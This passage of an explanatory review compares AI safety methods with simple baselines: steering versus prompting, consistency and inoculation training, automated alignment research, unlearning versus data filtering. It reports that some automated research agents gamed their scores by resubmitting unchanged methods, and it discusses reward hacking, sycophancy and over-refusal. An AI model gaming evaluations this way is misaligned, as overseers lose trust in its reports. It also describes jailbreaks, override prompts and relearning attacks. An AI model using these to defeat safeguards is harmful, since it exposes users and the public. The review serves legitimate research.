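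The prompt's score has held up. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) generated new prompts in the same way, and they scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B. An earlier paper, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), used four models and 210 open-ended prompts to test sparse autoencoders and three other tools for reading activations. All four tools could change what the models wrote, but they often made the text less coherent, and they did worse than simply prompting the model.

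These results are about making a model mention a topic, which is rarely a safety goal. They show how much control each method gives over a model's output, but a developer who wants to reduce deception would still have to test whether each method reduces it.

### Which costs AxBench matched

AxBench used the same kind of test and the same judge for all methods, and the same examples for the trained methods, but it did not make the methods cost the same.

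Prompting costs more per query than steering. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, the prompts averaged 93 tokens. At the $2 per million tokens assumed in the earlier example, that comes to about 19 cents per 1,000 queries, or $372 for 2 million. A steering vector adds almost nothing to the cost of each query, but somebody has to collect examples and compute it first. An autoencoder needs far more computation before anyone can steer with it, although the same one can then be used for thousands of concepts.

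Tuning gave steering an advantage, because each steering method could use the best of several strengths, while the prompt had no setting to adjust. A developer who tried several wordings might have done even better with the prompt.

AxBench measured little of the damage steering can do to a model's capabilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AxBench checked only whether answers stayed fluent and followed the instruction. A steered model could have become worse at mathematics or easier to jailbreak without losing any points.

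These differences seem unlikely to reverse the result on the larger model. The prompt won by a wide margin with no tuning, and its running cost would matter only to a company with an enormous number of queries.

### The defence of sparse autoencoders

AxBench's low scores for autoencoders were surprising because of a well-known demonstration. In May 2024, Anthropic turned up one feature inside its Claude model, which then mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers whatever the question.

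An independent replication tried to make Llama 3.1 8B bring up the Eiffel Tower just as obsessively. At low strengths nothing visible changed, and at high strengths the model wrote strings of "E E E E". The best strength was about half the size of the layer's usual activations, and the usable range around it was narrow. Even at that strength, adding the feature's direction scored only about 0.45 out of 2 on AxBench's scale. Clamping worked better than adding, and steering several Eiffel Tower features at once helped very little. A plain instruction to mention the tower in every response beat the best version of steering.

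Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench in May 2026. They argued that the features had done badly partly because they were poorly labeled, and they made three changes on Gemma-2-9B.

They took new labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", for example, received that label. They then dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They clamped these features and chose the best of 20 strengths for each one. They say that AxBench had used one strength for all features, but Wu, Yu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AxBench, say the strength was chosen for each concept.

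With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline and far better than the autoencoder features in AxBench. The paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting, the simplest baseline, still scored higher than these features.

The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was trained on the old concepts. Their new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them, so LoRA might have improved too. LoRA was not a strong competitor on this model anyway. When Wu, Yu and colleagues retrained it in the standard way, it scored between 0.55 and 0.58, well below LoReFT.

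Another problem is that the reply selects the best-matched features, so it only shows what autoencoders can do with concepts they represent well. A developer who needs to reduce sycophancy has to steer that concept, even if the autoencoder has a better feature for baseball. McIntosh and Zeitlin avoided a similar problem in Rwanda by making both organisations serve the same kind of household.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the prompt can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That would matter if the aim were to compare the methods as scientific ideas. But a developer choosing a method starts with a model that already follows instructions, so prompting it needs no further training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept much of this. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in research, where it can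 confirm that a feature does what its label describes.

### Better steering methods

Steering has improved considerably since AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained their interventions on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. They trained each intervention to make the answer with the concept more likely when added, and the answer without it more likely when reversed. They tried 72 combinations of settings for each method on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the larger Gemma-3 models.

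On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA trained this way scored about 0.80 on both lists of concepts, compared with 0.70 and 0.73 for the prompt. On the larger models, the prompt stayed ahead. It scored 1.08 to the best steering vector's 0.89 on Gemma-2-9B, 1.49 to 1.23 on Gemma-3-12B, and 1.55 to 1.27 on Gemma-3-27B.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) later reached 0.914 with LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, after choosing among four learning rates. Careful tuning matters, and a trained method has the best chance of beating a prompt on a small model that follows instructions poorly.

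Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. The method can steer some tokens strongly and others not at all. They report that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether such gains had side effects. They tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the two Gemma-2 models and measured fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation-steering method made the models express the concept more strongly than the prompt did without also doing more damage overall. On the 9B model, one version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but it worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. How much that damage matters depends on the weight given to each side effect,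 which Yang and colleagues had to choose to combine them. With requests in other languages, steering often remained effective, but the side effects tended to grow.

Steering compares better with prompting when the goal is a general disposition. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the two on five kinds of behaviour. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a prompt on Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. On misaligned behaviours, steering scored 71.3 and the prompt 69.4. But when the model had to imitate a public figure, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt 89.1. A vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it seems poor at supplying the facts and mannerisms of a particular person.

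Xenos and colleagues found a similar division between topics and dispositions. These are their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Goal | Unsteered | Prompt | Their steering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a topic (AxBench, out of 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers (out of 100) | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Personality trait (out of 100) | 60.7 | 70.4 | 82.4 |
| Emotion (out of 100) | 23.2 | 76.7 | 89.4 |

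The truthfulness result is the most relevant to safety, but the prompt in that test was weak. It made the model less truthful and informative than it was with no intervention. A competent developer would have noticed this and rewritten the prompt. The prompts were short instructions, such as one telling the model to focus on working the concept into its whole response, while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering settings separately for each concept. Their method may well improve truthfulness more than prompting does, but it needs to beat a prompt that at least makes the model more truthful than it is with no intervention.

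### When instructions fade

All of these tests used single requests, and prompts probably do worse in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research that found models drifting from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the original instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. A steering vector doesn't have this problem in the same form, because the researcher adds it again at every token.

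*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models kept following instructions over conversations of 50 turns. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns when models had to follow one instruction given at the start. It fell by 38% with three instructions from the start, and by 63% when the instructions arrived one after another. The best of the 11 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier settings and 40% in the hardest.

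The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that a model's drift tends to settle at a stable level.

Xenos and colleagues tested steering under these conditions. Qwen3-8B held 20-turn conversations about five concepts, and a judge checked what share of replies were fluent and included the concept. Over the conversations, that share fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt (standing instructions given at the start) and from 93% to 80% with their steering method. Steering finished nine points ahead, but five concepts are too few to show how general the advantage is.

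Older steering methods did much worse than the prompt. A simple difference-of-averages vector began at 36% and ended at 10%, as the model got stuck repeating itself. Steering solves the problem of long conversations only if the method keeps the text fluent.

Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt is a cheaper remedy. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that this often restores compliance to between 90% and 100%, and repeating a 93-token instruction would cost very little per message. Few developers would notice a model following an instruction less and do nothing about it, so the right baseline for a steering method meant for long conversations is a prompt that the developer repeats.

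### When users override the instruction

The strongest evidence for steering comes from tests in which users try to talk the model out of its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues first tested suppression without such users, so the model only had to avoid a concept. Prompting scored higher than steering, 1.30 to 1.04 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.26 to 1.03 on Gemma-3-27B.

They then chose 20 simple rules, similar to a ban on including telephone numbers, and wrote user messages that told the model to disregard its system prompt. The order reversed:

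| Defence | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Steering vector | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Steering scored at least twice as high as the better prompt on both models. Wu, Yu and colleagues explain that a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's. The vector changes the model's activations instead of adding text, so the attacker has no instruction to contradict. On the two smaller Gemma-2 models, steering scored higher than the prompt when applied at one layer and lower when applied at the other.

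They also tried many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering did much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but only about as well as one placed after it. Simply moving the instruction was therefore enough to match steering against this attack, but it made the model more vulnerable to the direct attack and more likely to reveal its instructions.

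A filter would have been a useful third method to compare. Wu, Yu and colleagues used small programs to check whether each answer broke a rule, and a company could run the same programs on every answer before the user sees it. For rules that a program can check, such a filter is probably cheaper and more reliable than either a prompt or a vector. The case for steering is stronger where no simple check exists, as with sycophancy, but these 20 rules don't cover that case.

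### When someone else holds the weights

Neither a prompt nor ordinary steering can protect a model from someone who has downloaded its weights, since that person can leave out both the prompt and the code that adds the steering vector.

A developer could build a constant vector into the weights, much as LoRA's changes can be merged into them. This would stop someone from removing it by accident. But a determined user could subtract the vector or cancel its effect by training the model further. They could also steer the model themselves. Xenos and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's activations bypassed its training to refuse harmful requests.

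The tests of fading and overriding assumed a user who could only write messages, so steering's good results there don't show how well it would hold up against a user who can edit the model. To find out, a developer should compare steering with other methods that change the weights or the training data, and measure how much work it takes such a user to undo each one.

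## Comparing new training methods with ordinary fine-tuning

New training methods have sometimes clearly beaten ordinary fine-tuning in tests. In other tests, most of the benefit came from the training data, and a developer could have had it without the new method. In one comparison, mixing 5% more ordinary data into the training set prevented more harmful behaviour than a newer technique did.

### Controls that isolate the method

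A team with a new training method usually collects examples of a failure, writes or generates better answers, and trains the model on those answers with the new procedure. If the trained model behaves better than the original, the improvement could come from the examples, the extra training or the procedure.

The control for this is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer token by token. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

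**loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]**

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The team should run ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and with the same compute as the new method, and tune both equally well.

Many methods also cost more than plain fine-tuning, for instance because they generate several answers to each prompt. The developer could have spent that money on more examples, so the comparison needs another control.

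| Compare the new method with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The untreated model | Whether the examples and procedure together do anything |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same examples | Whether the procedure adds anything to the examples |
| Plain fine-tuning on more examples, at equal cost | Whether the procedure is a better use of the money than more data |

The control should differ from the new method only in what is new. If the method's novelty is the source of its answers, the control should use the same prompts with answers from another source. If the novelty is an instruction added to the prompts, the control should leave out the instruction and keep everything else.

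### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reduce sycophancy by training models to ignore a user's hints. They recorded the model's answer to a plain question, added a sentence to the question in which the user favours a wrong answer, and fine-tuned the model to still give its original answer.

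This version trains on answers through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own current answers as the targets. The natural control is fine-tuning on answers from another source, and Irpan and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. They also tested DPO, which trains on the model's good answers along with the bad ones to avoid, and a second version of consistency training that matches the model's activations instead of its words. They tuned the learning rate for each method.

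The table shows how often two of the models resisted a wrong suggestion, and how accurately they answered general-knowledge questions without one.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B: resists | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
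| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Consistency of answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Consistency of activations | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Consistency training clearly beat plain fine-tuning on Gemma. It also won on Gemini, by about eight points when trained on answers, but plain fine-tuning had made Gemini worse than no training at all. The untreated model was the harder baseline to beat, and consistency training beat it by only about three points. Few competent developers would have fine-tuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model. On the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, DPO beat consistency training 72.0% to 61.7%, with similar accuracy.

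For jailbreaks, the control was stronger, because the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. On Gemma 3 27B, plain fine-tuning cut the share of successful attacks on one benchmark from 76.4% to 6.1%, and consistency training on answers cut it to 11.0%. But after plain fine-tuning, the model answered only 69.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4% after consistency training. On Gemini, by contrast, fewer attacks succeeded after consistency training than after plain fine-tuning (2.9% against 11.2%), but the model also answered fewer of the harmless requests (73.1% against 87.5%).

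In both cases the safer model also refused more, so these results don't show which training is better. Irpan and colleagues mention that other settings gave Gemini a smaller safety gain with fewer refusals. A fairer test would tune both methods to the same refusal rate and then compare successful attacks. It would also need more harmless requests, since this benchmark had only 105.

None of these controls shows what happens if a model simply trains on its own answers. Africa and Mani (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to testing this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways, producing 108 flawed models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Several of these methods generate a few answers and keep one by some rule, such as choosing the answer the model is most confident in.

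Consistency training usually reduced both reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. But training on the model's own answers without any selection produced much of the same improvement, so a developer could skip the selection step for these failures.

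Sycophancy usually got worse, and only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method. Consistency training spreads whatever the model already does, good or bad, which probably helps explain why these results differ from Google DeepMind's. Africa and Mani began with models already trained to be sycophantic, while Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model had originally behaved well.

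### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is unusually easy to compare cleanly with ordinary fine-tuning, because the two training sets differ only by an added instruction. Suppose a developer's examples teach a model to program but also to cheat by writing code that passes only the test it can see. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for this kind of cheating, then leaves it out when people use the model. The model then cheats less than if it had been trained on the unchanged examples.

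Two groups published inoculation prompting in October 2025. The technique adds an instruction to the training prompts that calls for the bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that this makes the behaviour less surprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Plain fine-tuning taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

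They also used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and it greatly reduced the misalignment on all three. To check whether any unusual prompt would have done the same, they wrote a placebo for one dataset. The placebo closely resembled a working instruction, except that it didn't mention the bad behaviour, and it had no protective effect.

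Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, compared the method with a simple prompting baseline, in which they trained the model on the unchanged examples and added a safety instruction only during testing. In the cheating experiment, they trained the 7-billion-weight model Qwen 2 entirely on code that cheated. All four inoculation instructions did better than the safety instruction, and with two of them the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. In an experiment on sycophancy, the best of seven safety instructions helped only slightly, while most inoculation instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced sycophancy.

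Inoculation therefore beat both plain fine-tuning and a prompt, but the wording matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A developer can screen wordings before training by checking how strongly each one brings out the bad behaviour. In four of five cases, that strength correlated with how well the instruction later worked (0.57 to 0.90). The screen failed in the fifth case, where the model didn't follow the instructions. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

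### Adding more ordinary data

A developer could instead dilute the bad examples with good ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares this with inoculation and several other defences. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. To test dilution, they added randomly chosen harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the training set, or about 270 examples.

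They also tested using a persona vector to steer the model towards being evil during training, so that training would change the weights less in that direction. Another version chose the 5% of extra data more carefully, favouring answers that deliberately misaligned models rated as much less likely than a normal model did, and leaving out refusals.

These are averages over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave harmful answers about the subject it was trained on. A high figure means the defence did not stop the model from learning its task, which matters to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models.

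| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

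Adding random ordinary data beat inoculation on all four datasets. It cut misaligned answers by almost 17 points, and selecting the examples more carefully cut them by about one more point. The stronger argument for selection is that it made the model's answers more coherent.

The persona vector protected the model slightly better than selected data did and kept it far more coherent, but it interfered with learning. In a separate test, reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's math accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. Ordinary data and inoculation did not cause this loss.

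This comparison may be unfair to inoculation because Kaczér and colleagues tuned the amount of added data but used one fixed inoculation instruction, and the wording can matter a great deal. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and inoculation worked much better on a 32-billion-weight model. Inoculation requires almost no extra computation, and the added data lengthens training by about 5%. Since both add so little, a developer should test them together as well as separately.

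Inoculation has become a baseline for newer methods. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tunes it somewhat, choosing the strongest of ten rewordings of one instruction. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares it with a steering-based defence under identical training settings. Identical settings keep the compute equal but can favour one method, as the tests of LoRA and PiSSA showed. The paper also reports that inoculation suppresses traits more strongly when the model trains on the prompts as well as the answers, so this choice can also affect the comparison.

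### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's automated alignment researchers searched for training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and wrote the code. They used each method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents saw one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions.

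The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

**share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)**

A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. Shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.34 but a geometric mean of about 0.17, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score well.

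For all ten failures, the top method beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

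The methods still reduced capability, because the tests Anthropic used to limit the loss could fail to detect a drop of around ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

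An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $960 excludes the cost of the GPUs, which would run for about 75 hours to train 150 methods.

The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while the humans had about four ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many scores inflates the agents' result, an effect known as the winner's curse. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

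Some agents deliberately exploited this noise. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The held-out results for the top methods are more trustworthy because they weren't used to rank those methods. A fair comparison would test both the agents' methods and the human ideas on new questions.

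Chen and colleagues also tested how much plain fine-tuning could reduce sycophancy. They repeated the search with limits on what the agents could change. They gave each version of the search at least 150 attempts and each method the same amount of compute.

| What the agents could use | Best share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on unmodified public data | 6.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning on any permitted data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% |
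| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Plain fine-tuning did much worse even when given as many attempts, which is good evidence that the training procedure mattered for sycophancy. But the versions did not use the same examples, each search ran only once, and the scores come from the same benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. The geometric mean also hides partial success. Plain fine-tuning with any permitted data closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but only about 1% on the hardest.

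In another experiment, an agent could choose training data but not invent training methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an alignment audit after training on about 2,400 examples produced by Claude Sonnet 5. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Well-chosen data can therefore achieve a lot without a new method, at least on the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

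For seven of the ten failures, the size of a method's training set had almost no correlation with its score. But the methods also differed in many other ways, so it would take a controlled experiment to show what would happen if a developer gave one method more examples.

The study has no prompt-only control, although a company that runs its own chatbot could easily use a prompt. One of the human proposals reprinted in the paper cites an experiment in which telling models to be honest raised their honesty under pressure by about 9 to 12 points. We don't know how much of the agents' improvement on deception a similar instruction would have produced.

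### Should a new method have to beat an automated search?

Outside safety research, AI agents already build strong baselines with little compute. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from scientific papers that had introduced new deep learning methods. They asked Claude Opus 5 for a reasonable baseline and limited its code to 30 minutes of running time, without a GPU or any pretrained model. The typical baseline achieved 95.5% of the published method's improvement over a trivial guess. On 12 tasks, the baseline did at least as well as the published method.

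This evidence is limited because the agent could read the published score for most tasks, though not the test answers, 23 of its 180 attempts produced nothing that could be scored, and the tasks had nothing to do with safety. But the comparison takes half an hour of computing, so it is hard to justify skipping it to save computing time.

When a safety failure is well defined and has several good benchmarks, a team that designs a method by hand should compare it with the best method AI agents can find using the same model, training compute and limit on lost capability. The search may not need to be long, because on deception the agents' top-ranked method did no better in conversational audits than a mid-ranked one, and on prompt injection it did only slightly better.

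Researchers who use agents to search for a method still need the simpler controls. The search can show that a hand-designed method is unnecessary, but plain fine-tuning on the same examples shows which part of the method works. Agents also need a benchmark to measure their results, so they can't yet provide a baseline for a failure that doesn't have one.

A hand-designed method can still be useful if it loses to a search, because the agents doing the search build on published work. In single runs on sycophancy without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with a literature review and 20.7% without one. A fair search should therefore give the agents the earlier literature but not the new method. The team should also report how many methods the agents tried.

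## Comparing unlearning and refusal training with filtering

A company that runs its own model can often hide dangerous knowledge with a filter about as well as with the weaker unlearning methods. Trained classifiers have stopped far more jailbreaks than refusal training alone. These filters offer no protection for models with published weights. For those models, the effects of removing dangerous text before training have lasted longer than those of unlearning in several tests, though estimates of how much longer range from 1.5 times to more than ten times.

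### Two kinds of filter

The two kinds of filter described earlier, one for training data and one for inputs and outputs, differ in what they cost and who can remove them:

| | Training-data filter | Input or output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Once, before pretraining | On every query |
| Adding it to a finished model | Requires pretraining again | Takes little work |
| Who can remove it | Anyone with the weights, by fine-tuning on the missing material | Anyone who runs the model themselves |
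| Result of a mistake | The model lacks some harmless knowledge | A user gets an unnecessary refusal |

Filtering training data is therefore a cheap baseline only for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer with a finished model would have to pretrain again, which would cost more than almost any unlearning method.

### Unlearning against prompts and filters

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer needs a forget set of text about the unwanted subject and a retain set of other text. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

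**loss = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + λ·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²**

Here h(x) is the model's activations at one layer when it reads text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at that layer. The texts x_f and x_r come from the forget and retain sets, u is a random direction, c sets its size, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction, which leaves the later layers little useful information. The second keeps the activations for other text near their original values.

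In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether prompts and filters could serve the same purpose as unlearning on three benchmarks. They assumed a user who can only send messages to the model and doesn't try to get around the safeguard.

The first benchmark measures how familiar a model seems with the Harry Potter books. Instructing Llama-2-7B in a short prompt to answer as if it had never known about them halved its score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. The prompt also reduced accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense from 57.7% to 18.9%, compared with 55.7% after unlearning.

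The second uses 4,000 questions about invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. A prompt had no effect. A filter that looked for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the answers it should have blocked, and none of the others. GPT-4 worked well as a filter, but Llama-2-7B worked badly, blocking about 90% of the harmless answers when it had ten authors to check for.

The third benchmark, WMDP, has multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. The filter was again Llama-2-7B, which judged whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam. If it judged that a question would not, the main model was instructed to give a wrong answer.

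| Method | Hazardous biology (lower is better) | Hazardous computer security (lower is better) | College biology | Virology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 68.1% | 52.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 63.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 66.7% | 48.2% | 56.6% |

Thaker and colleagues describe prompts and filters as comparable to fine-tuning. That description fits SSD, an older unlearning method, which scored 50.2% on hazardous biology and only 40.7% on general knowledge. But RMU removed much more hazardous knowledge than the filter, scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also reduced scores on ordinary virology to the level of guessing, while the filter left most of that knowledge intact. The filter was a small model given an untuned question, so a developer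 could probably narrow RMU's lead with some effort.

Some later papers include these baselines. *GUARD* (2025), for example, compares its method with prompting and output filtering, as well as with methods that change the model's weights.

### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

The main argument for unlearning over a filter is that unlearning changes the weights, so it should still work after the developer publishes them. That holds only if the removed knowledge doesn't come back when someone trains the model further.

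Further training often restores unlearned knowledge, even by accident. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, describes models that regained biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the format of the new text matters more than its topic. Forgotten facts about people came back after training on sentences about other people in the same format, but not after training on sentences about the same people in a different format. A company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning without noticing.

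*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that standard unlearning methods fail quickly under fine-tuning. It proposes training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one, which slows relearning substantially but takes extra compute.

Other methods seem to last longer without this step. After the unlearning method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model answered only 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, even after researchers fine-tuned it on related material. In a harder test, the figure rose to 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned its models on a tenth of the material they were supposed to have forgotten, and one version stayed close to a model that had never seen it. These results are encouraging, but the relearning was brief, and an attacker may train for much longer.

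Comparing such methods requires care because they can leave models with different accuracy on the forgotten subject. If one method leaves a model with 30% accuracy and another leaves it with 40%, the size of each later increase is weak evidence of which method is more durable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saves many versions of each model during unlearning and compares those with almost the same accuracy on that subject. Models trained with the paper's own method still recovered less knowledge afterwards.

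### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never read dangerous text would be harder to retrain. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from the data for some of them.

Their full filter first checks documents against a keyword list, which about 91% pass, and then uses a small classifier to select which of the rest to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. They also tried the keyword list alone, removing every document it flagged, or about 8% of the pretraining data. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

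O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful text. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

On the repaired test, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no harmful purpose, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

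The researchers also thought that teaching a model false information about biological threats might protect it better than leaving the subject out, so they had another model write misleading documents and added them to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two work well together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and dangerous information in the prompt at once. Filtering also seems poorly suited to changing a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suggest that precise facts come from a few documents that a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness can come from almost anywhere in the training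 data. If so, filtering is a good baseline for methods that remove knowledge but not for methods that reduce sycophancy.

Ten thousand steps may be little protection against an attacker who already has suitable text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that such an attacker could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, and note that creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000. Maiwald and colleagues' experiments support this view. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that process protein sequences instead of language. With the removed data available for fine-tuning, restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

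### Newer results on filtering

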